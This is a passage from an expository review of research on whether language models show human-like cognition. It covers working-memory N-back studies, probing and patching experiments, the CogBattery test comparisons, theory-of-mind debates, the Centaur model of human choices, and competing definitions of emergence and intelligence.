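The precision account comes from Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained small transformers from scratch only on the N-back task. Their main model had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward network, so it had to rely on attention. They trained 50 of these models for each N, on 800 series of 24 letters. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter N places back, and accuracy was higher where that letter got more attention.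 Accuracy fell as N rose from 1 to 6.

Gong and Zhang measured the spread of attention by its entropy. For the letter at position $i$, with weights $w_{ij}$ on the letters up to that point,

$$H_i=-\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 if one letter gets all the weight, and about 3.2 if 24 letters share it equally. Total entropy over all positions rose with N as accuracy fell, so the researchers suggested that spreading attention more widely might cause the decline.

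The correlation doesn't establish that the spread causes the errors, because poor learning could produce both. A model that has learned a task badly is unlikely to favour one letter. Most of the larger variants, with two layers or several heads, also got over 95% right at every N tested. Gong and Zhang pointed to the slight declines that remained and concluded that the limit is inherent to transformers, but they warned against comparing such a simplified model directly with pretrained LLMs.

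A theorem in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the precision account some support. It proves that attention must eventually spread out as a list grows, because a trained model's attention scores stay within a limited range. But attention can still be sharp on short lists. When Google's Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 across its heads and reached 14.8 in one of them. A head with the average gap could give one of 24 letters up to 93% of the weight, and the head with the widest gap could give one of a thousand tokens over 99.9%. The theorem also doesn't explain why 6-back is harder than 1-back, because a 6-back series contains no more letters.

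### Several letters in one vector

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that a two-layer transformer can learn working-memory tasks perfectly, but a diverse set of pretrained LLMs get worse as the memory load increases. The LLMs' errors were also biased towards recent items.

The researchers traced the errors to how LLMs store the items. A model encodes several items in overlapping form instead of copying the one it needs from the context, so it has to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly. When the researchers suppressed information about the content of the items, performance improved. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and the errors changed with it.

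Models with better working memory also did better on standard benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues compare this to the link between working memory and intelligence in people, but it is weak evidence of a similarity, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

These findings show that competing content causes memory errors, but imprecise attention could also cause errors in the same model. Separating the two causes requires checking where models attended on the trials they got wrong.

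### Where attention goes when a model is wrong

Dongyu Gong, who had proposed the precision account with Zhang, ran that check two years later and reached the opposite conclusion. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved series and then the test series, with the correct answers to earlier letters filled in. Showing these answers makes a model less likely to do 1-back by mistake, a problem that distorted earlier N-back results.

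Sensitivity (d′, where 0 is chance) fell steadily:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median d′ of the 15 models | 2.57 | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Lures caused most of the errors. On 2-back, the median model answered "match" to about 85% of real matches, 79% of lures one place off target, and only 4% of other non-matches. So the models behaved almost like a person who says "match" whenever a letter seems familiar, with little regard for exactly where it appeared.

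Gong then used a method called patching to find the attention heads that the models use for the task. He ran each model on two prompts that differed only in the letter N places back, so that the correct answer was "match" for one and "no match" for the other. He copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer shifted towards the first run's answer. The answer depends most on the heads that cause the largest shift.

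When models missed a match, their top five attention heads had usually attended to the right letter. In the median model, attention was off target in 16% of misses at 2-back and 7% at 3-back. Often the heads attended to the right letter but their output still favoured the wrong answer. In many other misses, their output favoured the right answer, but later layers lost it.

Some models differ widely from the medians. In Qwen2.5-14B, the biggest model tested, attention was off target in 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Gong's explanation is that larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five are a poorer guide to the whole. In support of this, disabling the top heads lowered d′ at 2-back by only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-14B but by 1.71 in the smallest Pythia. The explanation fits GPT-2 large less well. Its attention was off target in 72% of misses at 2-back, but its top heads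 clearly mattered, since disabling them lowered d′ by 1.16, or about half.

False alarms are a bigger complication. When a model wrongly answered "match" to a lure, its attention had gone to a neighbouring line in more than nine cases out of ten, which is roughly what the precision account predicts. Gong attributes this to search by content rather than to attention being too blurred to pick out one position. The heads respond to letters that are the same as the current one, and a lure is the same letter. Even on this explanation, the model attended to the wrong item, so the evidence that models find the right item is good for missed matches but much weaker for lures.

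### Information that is present and unused

Gong's main evidence about lures comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. He trained it to tell whether the current letter had appeared earlier at the right distance, which makes it a match, or at a lure's distance. He scored both the probe and the model's own preference for "match" by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

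| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference, median AUC | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe, median AUC | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the median model, the probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that had fooled the model at 2-back and 86% at 3-back. So the activations contained information about where the letter had appeared, but the answer hardly reflected it. This gap was smaller in the GPT-2 family at 3-back, where the probe's AUC was only 0.84 to 0.89 and some of the information had disappeared by the last layer.

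A badly placed decision threshold can also produce a gap like this. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a logical conclusion was valid. But its score for "yes" relative to "no" tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (an AUC of 0.887), and moving the threshold raised its accuracy to 81%. A bad threshold can't explain Gong's result, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The N-back models' own scores barely separated matches from lures, so no threshold would have made the models good at telling them apart.

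The probe had an advantage, since it was trained on labelled examples of this exact distinction, while the model was given three solved series. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available in a model's activations, which doesn't mean the model uses it. Here the information was available but went unused, and the probe can't show why.

Other researchers have found the same kind of gap in quite different tasks. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), probes could locate the relevant item in a long text almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly or answered that the item was missing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with competing variables. A probe recovered the correct value on 74% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

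The gap also exists for facts stored in a model's parameters. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer to a question in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe on its activations ranked that answer above every wrong one. A wrong answer is thus poor evidence that a model lacks the information, whether it came from the prompt or from training.

### Removing the competition

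To find out what causes the errors, Gong changed the models' internal activity while they worked. He multiplied the attention scores of the important heads by a constant, so that the highest-scoring item received a larger share of the attention.

To remove interference, he first found the directions in which a model's vectors differ from one letter to another. With 20 letters, there are 19 such directions. On every line except the target, he then replaced each vector $h$ with

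$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h-\mu)\,UU^{\top}$$

where $\mu$ is an average vector, the columns of $U$ are the 19 directions, and $\alpha$ is the share to remove. The vector still records that there was a letter on that line, but gives less information about which letter it was.

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpening attention | +0.05 |
| Suppressing the identity of competing letters | +0.60 |
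| Suppressing 19 random directions instead | −0.03 |

Suppressing competing letters helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N that remained after excluding two in which the model started at chance. Removing half of the letter information cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%. The hit rate barely changed, from 81% to 83%, so the models did not simply become more reluctant to answer "match".

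The sharpening result is hard to reconcile with the idea that blurred attention causes the errors. Gong also tried several degrees of sharpening and flattening on all heads at once, at 2-back and 3-back. In most of the 30 cases, attention somewhat flatter than normal gave the best score, and sharper attention was best in only two.

Gong's suppression edit removed the letter information at every layer, so it weakened both the lure's effect on the decision and whatever had drawn attention to the lure. The gain is therefore strong evidence that competing content causes the errors, but weaker evidence that the damage happens only after attention has found the right letter, as the strict interference account requires. The method also can't be used to repair the errors, because the experimenter has to know which line is the target.

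### What a second layer changes

Gong and Zhang's one-layer transformers have a real limit. Suppose attention is perfectly precise, giving half its weight to the current letter and half to the letter N places back. If K contributes 3 to the decision and B contributes 1, two Ks give a weighted total of 3, two Bs give 1, and one of each gives 2 in either order. Matches and non-matches both average 2, so the model can't identify a match by a high total. The averages are equal whatever numbers we assign to the letters.

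A one-layer model can detect a match only by changing how much attention it gives a letter when that letter is the same as the current one. Gong proved this in general and confirmed it on 720 trained one-layer models. When he replaced their attention with a fixed mixture of the two relevant positions, d′ dropped to about zero at every N. Since attention weights add up to one, every other letter in the series affects the change in attention that signals a match.

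Even here, the details don't fit the precision account. If imprecision caused the decline, the correct position's advantage over its neighbours should shrink as N grows. Gong found no steady decrease, and the size of the advantage didn't predict how often a model made errors on lures. Sharpening these models' attention made them worse at 1-back to 5-back.

With a second layer, the model can do the task in two steps. The first layer copies the letter from N places back to the current position, and the second compares the two letters there without involving the rest of the series. As expected, trained two-layer models with learned position codes did the task almost perfectly. Their d′ was between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N, and even a d′ of 6 corresponds to about 99.9% hits and 0.1% false alarms. A single model that was told which N applied did even better on every N from 1 to 6. Two layers were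 not enough when the model had no position code, or had one that only gives more weight to nearer letters and so can't single out a distance of exactly three.

Depth makes a similar difference for induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer's size must grow in proportion to the length of the text, where size is the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of precision. With two layers, it is enough for size to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

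The pretrained models in Gong's study have between 6 and 48 layers, more than enough for 2-back. This undermines the conclusion that the limit is inherent to transformers. The architecture allows an almost perfect method, but general training on text didn't lead these models to use it. More of the same training doesn't seem to help much, since d′ at 2-back in Pythia rose from chance to nearly its final value between training steps 1,000 and 8,000. Training on text may not teach the method because noticing that a word occurred recently often helps a model predict ordinary text, while knowing that it was exactly three words ago is hardly ever necessary.

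Developers might not be able to remove the limit without making an LLM worse at other things. The two-layer models had nothing else to learn, but an LLM uses the same vectors for grammar, facts and everything else, which may make some interference unavoidable.

### Larger models and other tasks

Gong tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single task that used artificial series of letters. Size made little difference within that range. At 3-back, Pythia scored 1.40 with 70 million parameters and 1.26 with 6.9 billion. But Llama 3.1 70B did very well at 3-back in Hu and Lewis's test, which used a different answer format, so we can't assume that Gong's curve extends to larger models. In Gong's tests, removing competing letters helped larger models more than smaller ones, which suggests that interference doesn't fade with size, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

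For bigger models, the evidence comes only from behaviour. The models that Wang and Sun tested, which lost accuracy as old values piled up, ranged up to more than 600 billion parameters. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models could repeat a series of digits almost perfectly but did very badly when they had to reverse it. The paper links this to interference while the model manipulates the digits, which is plausible because the digits are equally available in both tasks. But models get far more practice at copying text forwards than backwards, and nobody looked inside these models to see which explanation is right.

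### A mechanism shared with people?

According to interference theories of human working memory, items remain available but compete when a person needs one of them. Gong's account of LLMs closely resembles this, as does that of Xiong and colleagues. The word "share" in Gong's title is well supported for models, because three families trained on different data mostly showed the same pattern. There is less evidence that models and people share it.

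The decline with N is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because very different systems produce it. Gong also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one item at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary. With a summary of 512 numbers, they solved the task at every N. With 32 numbers, their d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N rose, presumably because they ran out of storage. From the scores alone, that decline might also have been attributed to interference.

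Liang and colleagues point to decades of research showing that human N-back scores depend on people's choice of strategy as well as their control of interference. The direction of interference in models also varies. Xiong and colleagues found a bias towards recent items, whereas Chattaraj and Raj attribute 56% of errors in reporting the latest value to intrusions from early values.

A more basic objection is that a model can look up every letter in N-back. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) therefore tests models on information that is not in the prompt. Interference theorists could reply that keeping items available isn't the main difficulty for people either. That reply makes the comparison with people more reasonable, but only for selecting and using an item.

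Gong had no human participants, and he acknowledges that behaviour alone can't show whether a person retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one. In a model, he could observe both steps and delete the competing letters. He compares the models with a theory of human memory inferred mostly from errors and response times, so they match that theory rather than a mechanism anyone has observed in people.

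## Do human-like test results show human-like processes?

Psychologists can't observe thoughts directly, so they infer mental processes from behaviour. In the Stroop test, for example, someone sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink. People make more mistakes when the word and the ink conflict than when they match. The usual explanation is that adults read automatically and need a form of mental control to avoid saying the word. A language model that also makes more mistakes when the two conflict doesn't necessarily have the same kind of control or the same trouble using it.

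How much the effect tells us depends on how likely it would be without the human-like process. Let $E$ be the effect and $H$ the hypothesis that a human-like process produced it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a model with the human process would show the effect 90% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. Seeing the effect then multiplies the odds that the model has the human process by only 1.5. An LLM without the process may well show the effect often, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote, some of which describes these very experiments. A model is less likely to match the size of the effect in people, the kinds of mistakes they make and the correlations between their results on different tests by accident than to show the effect at all.

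### The same test can measure different things

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for things they could not verify directly, such as personality. One check is whether the test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar things, and only with those.

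A test can be valid for one group but not another. A word problem in English measures arithmetic in children who speak English, but it partly measures reading in children who are still learning the language. Similarly, a list-recall test designed for people may not test an LLM's memory if the list stays in its context window.

### Thirteen tests and 54 models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared models and people on an unusually wide range of tests. They turned 13 classic psychological tests into text and gave them to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The tests covered working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). For each test, they used human results from an earlier study, usually with a record for each participant.

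| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary non-matches | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop: added errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
| Digit span: accuracy forwards minus backwards | 5 points | 42 points |
| Accuracy on false-belief stories | 98% | 77% |
| Chance that a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one | 71% | 57% |

On the first three tests, the models showed the same effects as people, though the details were quite different. They mistook lures for matches in 2-back, and did worse when colours conflicted and when repeating digits in reverse.

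The clearest case is digit span, where models repeated all nine digits in a series correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to reverse just three digits, models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%. A person who could repeat nine digits but had trouble reversing three would be very unusual. Because the digits remained in the models' input, Hou and colleagues say these scores don't measure memory capacity.

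In 2-back tests, people accept some lures but reject most ordinary non-matches. The models wrongly accepted a third of the ordinary non-matches too, and barely distinguished real matches from lures. They may partly have misunderstood the task. CogBattery gives no practice, whereas Gong's models saw three solved series first and accepted only about 4% of ordinary non-matches.

Because a language model can't see ink, its version of the Stroop test gives the colour as a written label, which the model has to report while ignoring the word. When the two conflicted, models answered with the word 38% of the time and people 4% of the time. People have to suppress a habit they acquired over years of reading, whereas a model receives both the word and the colour as text and may pick the wrong one.

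One of the memory tests did not test the models' memory, because the word list was still in their input. People who go through a list of 16 words five times recall about seven after the first round and one or two more after each further round. The models gave an average of 13.5 words after the first round and slightly fewer in later rounds.

### What the models knew about their own answers

Hou and colleagues asked models two-choice questions in French and had them rate how sure they were. The models were right less often than people (66% against 72%) but more confident (86% against 79%). The models' ratings also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers. A right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

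The models' token probabilities were much more informative than their stated ratings. In the 41 models with enough data to compare the two, the same figure was 76% for the probabilities and 57% for the ratings. As in Gong's N-back experiments, the models contained information that mostly didn't appear in what they wrote.

In another test, models had to sort strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B sorted 87% of the strings correctly and bet low every time. Hou and colleagues then retested 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, trying the labels both ways round, and 30 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The constant bets therefore mostly reflected a preference for a label rather than confidence.

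### Which models do these averages describe?

The averages weight all models equally, from those with less than a billion parameters to one with 141 billion, and some gaps shrink a lot among the larger models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, added Stroop errors were only about 4 points above the human figure, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence ratings were nearly as informative as people's. There were only a few false-belief stories, and seven of the nine models got them all right, which put them above the human average. The remaining gap comes entirely from the other two. However, the excess of false alarms in 2-back did not shrink among these models, where it was 35 points.

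A more serious limitation is that only three of the 54 models, Qwen3 4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, had a reasoning phase before answering. On 2-back, these fairly small models did far better than the rest, and only they separated matches from lures better than people do. Three models are too few to say much, but a reasoning phase may matter more than size on this test. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so we can't infer from their results how the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

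The researchers also didn't test people on the text versions, so the change of format could explain some of the difference between models and people. People who could see nine digits would surely repeat them correctly more than a third of the time. Finally, they chose the main measure for each test after seeing initial results, which makes it easier to end up with measures that show large differences.

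### Do the usual groupings hold?

Psychologists classify digit span and N-back as tests of "working memory" partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. If the label means the same thing for models, a model's score on one working-memory test should help predict its score on another, even after accounting for its general ability.

Hou and colleagues tested whether psychologists' groupings of 13 tests help predict language models' scores. Leaving out one family of models at a time, they used the remaining families to learn to predict a score on one test from a general factor in the other twelve. They then added the average score on the other tests in the same group and checked whether predictions for the left-out family improved. The typical error fell by 3%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. Of the 600,600 ways to sort the tests into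 groups of the same sizes, about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

To check that their method could detect real groups, the researchers tried it on simulated scores with groups about as strong as those in human data. In 97 of 100 simulations, the right grouping beat at least 95% of the alternatives, which makes the negative result more convincing. In a sample of 345 people, tests in the same group correlated more strongly than tests in different groups, by 0.16 on average. The models showed no such difference, but this doesn't prove that they differ from people, because the gap between people and models was too uncertain to rule out chance.

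Groups might also be hard to find simply because models differ enormously in size. The general factor, which explained 39% of the variation in scores, was closely related to the number of parameters. People differ from one another far less than models do.

For now, a reader who sees "working memory" in a table of model scores learns where the test came from but little about what the model did. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming the behaviour instead, for example "self-referential response consistency" rather than "LLM selfhood". Such names are clumsier, but they don't imply more than the test can support.

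### Theory of mind

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In a classic false-belief test, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. The correct answer is the old place, because the character doesn't know about the move.

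In early 2023 Michal Kosinski published a preprint suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in LLMs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes his later version, in which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children did.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded by making small changes to such stories. In one original, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original and failed the altered version, much as other models did with altered reasoning problems. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues ran a wider set of tests.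 GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony and other non-literal language.

CogBattery reused Strachan's stories, including some in which the character's belief is true. Models got 89% of these right, against 77% of the false-belief stories. A model that always named the object's original location would pass every false-belief story and fail the others, so that shortcut can't explain the results. But the number of models that answered all 14 main questions correctly ranged from 16 to 34 of 54, depending on how the researchers presented the stories. A model whose performance depends on the prompt's layout may have some ability to reason about other minds, but a single score is poor evidence of how far that ability goes. The published stories may also be in the models' training data. Hou and colleagues did not check whether they were.

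### A model trained to behave like a participant

Tests like these measure human-like behaviour in models trained for other purposes. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to predict what people do in experiments. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and finetuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on it. Training adjusted only newly added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and penalised the model only for errors in predicting the participants' choices.

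For participants it had not seen in training, Centaur's average penalty per choice was 0.44, measured with the same negative logarithm that developers use to train LLMs. This corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64% (geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised models from cognitive science. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

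Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, another added a third option to a gambling task, and another tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 had left out. After training, Centaur's internal activations also predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. The published version in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), presents this work as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition.

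### Predicting a choice and making one

In Centaur's main test, the model predicts a participant's next choice from their real choices so far. A very simple rule can do well at that. Suppose a person plays one slot machine for the 50 rounds when it pays best, then another for the 50 rounds when that one pays best. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

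Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play using its own earlier choices. In a task like the one above, it adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting people's choices but switched machines more convincingly. On a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, Centaur made far more errors than people.

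The two teams disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play this task by itself and reported human-like exploration, but Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour did not change with the number of choices left the way people's does. Binz and colleagues estimated the tendency to seek information, while Namazova and colleagues measured the share of best choices. The results could therefore both be correct, but Centaur would then resemble people only partly on this task.

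### Does Centaur use the task at all?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices. They tested it on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it did so on two.

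Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The J experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the prompt still contained the record of a participant who plainly wasn't answering J every time. Centaur's job was to predict that participant, so it made sense to ignore the instruction to always answer J. As Liu and Ding point out, Centaur also did significantly better on every task with the complete original text, so it did use some of the information they removed.

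In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way and tested whether they relied only on the order of past choices. They kept the sequence of choices but replaced what participants saw, and the outcomes they got, with generic placeholders. The models lost 76% of what they had gained from training and fell below chance, showing that the order of past choices was not enough to explain their performance.

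Their other results are less favorable to the idea of a general model of the mind. When they let training adjust more parameters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, only three of their fourteen trained models beat a Qwen3 14B that had not been trained on human choices, although most of the fourteen were smaller than it.

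### Does prediction explain anything?

Another objection would apply even if Centaur's predictions were perfect. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and so rule out some results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. Centaur could probably learn to predict invented data showing that pattern as readily as real data, so its success on real data does little to explain why human memory works as it does. Orr and colleagues call it a model of behaviour without cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

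In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call treating human-level results as a sign of human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task but no training on it. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without such training also matched brain scans about as closely. If several different systems fit equally well, the fit can't show which of them, if any, works as people do.

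Binz accepts part of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. A benchmark would be useful because human choices are partly random, so a theory that predicts 60% of them could be close to the best possible or missing a lot. If a model predicts more, the theory has left something unexplained.

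In one example from the *Nature* paper, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of varying reliability. DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, and in all of them people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which predicted choices as well as Centaur did. The weighted rule is what explains the choices, and anyone can read it and test it on new participants. Centaur's predictions showed where the earlier rule failed, and they could do so no matter how differently Centaur works from people.

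## What would make an emergent ability count as cognition?

We can't tell from test scores alone whether a model thinks, so we need other criteria. Complexity scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed quite different ones. Addition is a good case for comparing them, because there are several ways to get a sum right and hardly anyone believes a pocket calculator thinks.

### A shorter description of the system

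Krakauer and colleagues argue that most claims about emergence in LLMs ignore what the word means in complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. On their account, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour without the details of its parts. For example, one could in principle predict how a fluid flows by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics needs only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure.

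This definition doesn't require a surprise or a sudden change, and a jump in accuracy as models grow is not enough to meet it. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop. Its performance then jumps even though nothing has emerged.

The full description of a model that adds is a list of its billions of parameters. A much shorter description might be "it adds each column from the right and carries". Correct answers can't show that this description is true, because every correct adder gives the same answers, however it works. To be true, the description has to match what happens inside the network.

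Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. The last column applies them to addition:

| Condition | What it means | In a model that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More parts of the same kind produce a new organisation with a shorter description | Larger networks use a method where smaller ones memorised sums |
| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly at some point, as when water freezes | The change to a method happens within a narrow range of sizes |
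| Compression | The system uses a compact internal representation to do better | The network works with digits and carries instead of whole sums |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" from which it can build the rest | A few components combine to represent any number |
| Generalisation | What the system learned for one task helps with different ones | The same method works for longer numbers or in base 9 |

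Column addition compresses a table of sums into far fewer cases. A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, and a table for twenty-digit numbers needs about 8 × 10³⁹. Someone who adds by columns only has to know how to add two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Those 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases are enough for numbers of any length.

GPT-3's rise in accuracy from 8% to 80% on three-digit sums is weak evidence for the first two conditions at most, because it doesn't show that anything inside the model reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for emergence in LLMs provocative but incomplete.

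### Simple parts or rich data

Squeezing quartz produces a voltage because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases "knowledge-out" emergence, because simple parts produce complex behaviour. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, which take up structure from a complex environment.

Emergence is also possible in knowledge-in systems. Evolution shaped every bird in a flock, but three rules (keep your distance, match your neighbours' direction, stay together) describe how the flock moves. Emergence is harder to establish in these systems, though, because their structure may have come straight from the environment. An LLM's training text contains many sums and explanations of carrying. If training fitted the parameters to all this piece by piece, then "learned" is an adequate word for the result. The case for emergence weakens as the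 text contains more information about the world.

Havlík (2025) disagrees in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that each artificial neuron does only simple arithmetic, while an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole. He also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter a trained network as much as starting again with new random weights. This shows how hard it is to predict a network in detail from its parts, but not that the network has a short description, which is what Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

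Disagreements about emergence partly reflect different definitions. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. A piece of gold, for example, is shiny even though a single gold atom isn't. By this standard, addition is emergent in any network that can do it, because no single parameter can add. It is also emergent in a calculator, because no single transistor can add.

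Emergence isn't enough for cognition, however we define emergence. The wetness of water is emergent, for example, but water doesn't think. It also isn't obvious that cognition requires emergence. If engineers designed every part of a machine that could reason about anything, few people would deny that it reasoned just because its abilities didn't surprise the engineers.

### Calculators and mathematicians

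Krakauer and colleagues therefore make a second distinction, between emergent capability and emergent intelligence. They define intelligence as using compact internal descriptions to solve a broad range of problems. People often do this by analogy, as when they use the inverse-square law to describe gravity, electric forces and sound.

Calculators contain many efficient methods, but they can't relate one method to another or modify a rule to get a new ability. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that calculators are capable but not intelligent. They describe a gifted mathematician as something closer to an analogy-making system, usually rather poor at calculation, than to a vast collection of calculators. They think LLMs have at best shown emergent capability.

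On this view, perfect addition is very little evidence of cognition. A better test is whether the model can adapt its method to a new problem. Someone who understands carrying can add hours and minutes as soon as they learn that minutes carry at 60. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols by trial and error, and their brain activity came to reflect a hidden context. In people, a spoken explanation produced the same organisation of brain activity within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this kind of change in an LLM.

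LLMs respond to explanations, as GPT-4 did when it scored above chance on many tasks with changed rules. Nobody can tell from a model's answers alone whether an explanation changes the model in the way it changes people, because that depends on the mechanisms behind the answers.

### Does intelligence have to be efficient?

Krakauer and colleagues also require efficiency. They reserve "intelligence" for learning and solving problems quickly, with compact methods and little energy, and sum this up as "less is more". LLMs, which need huge amounts of text and electricity, do badly by this standard.

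Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reject the requirement in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, where they argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous report on the comment, includes their example that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year.

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate three kinds of efficiency. Compactness matters because a compact method works on new cases, as the 200 column rules do and a table of sums doesn't. Energy use seems irrelevant. If two machines run the same method and one has a wasteful power supply, it would be strange to call that one less intelligent. Speed of learning is in between. The chess master who learned slowly is just as good at chess, but would probably also be slow to learn a new game, and coping with new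 problems is much of what people mean by intelligence.

Efficiency can't be enough either, since a calculator adds using far less energy than any mathematician. In Krakauer and colleagues' example, the calculator falls short because it can't adapt its methods. They themselves write of "this human form of intelligence" and call compact solutions the hallmark of intelligence for "our cognitively limited species". A system with far more memory and power would have less need to conserve them. A general definition can reasonably require compact, reusable methods, but low energy use is a feature of the kind of intelligence that evolved in us.

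### Block's look-up table

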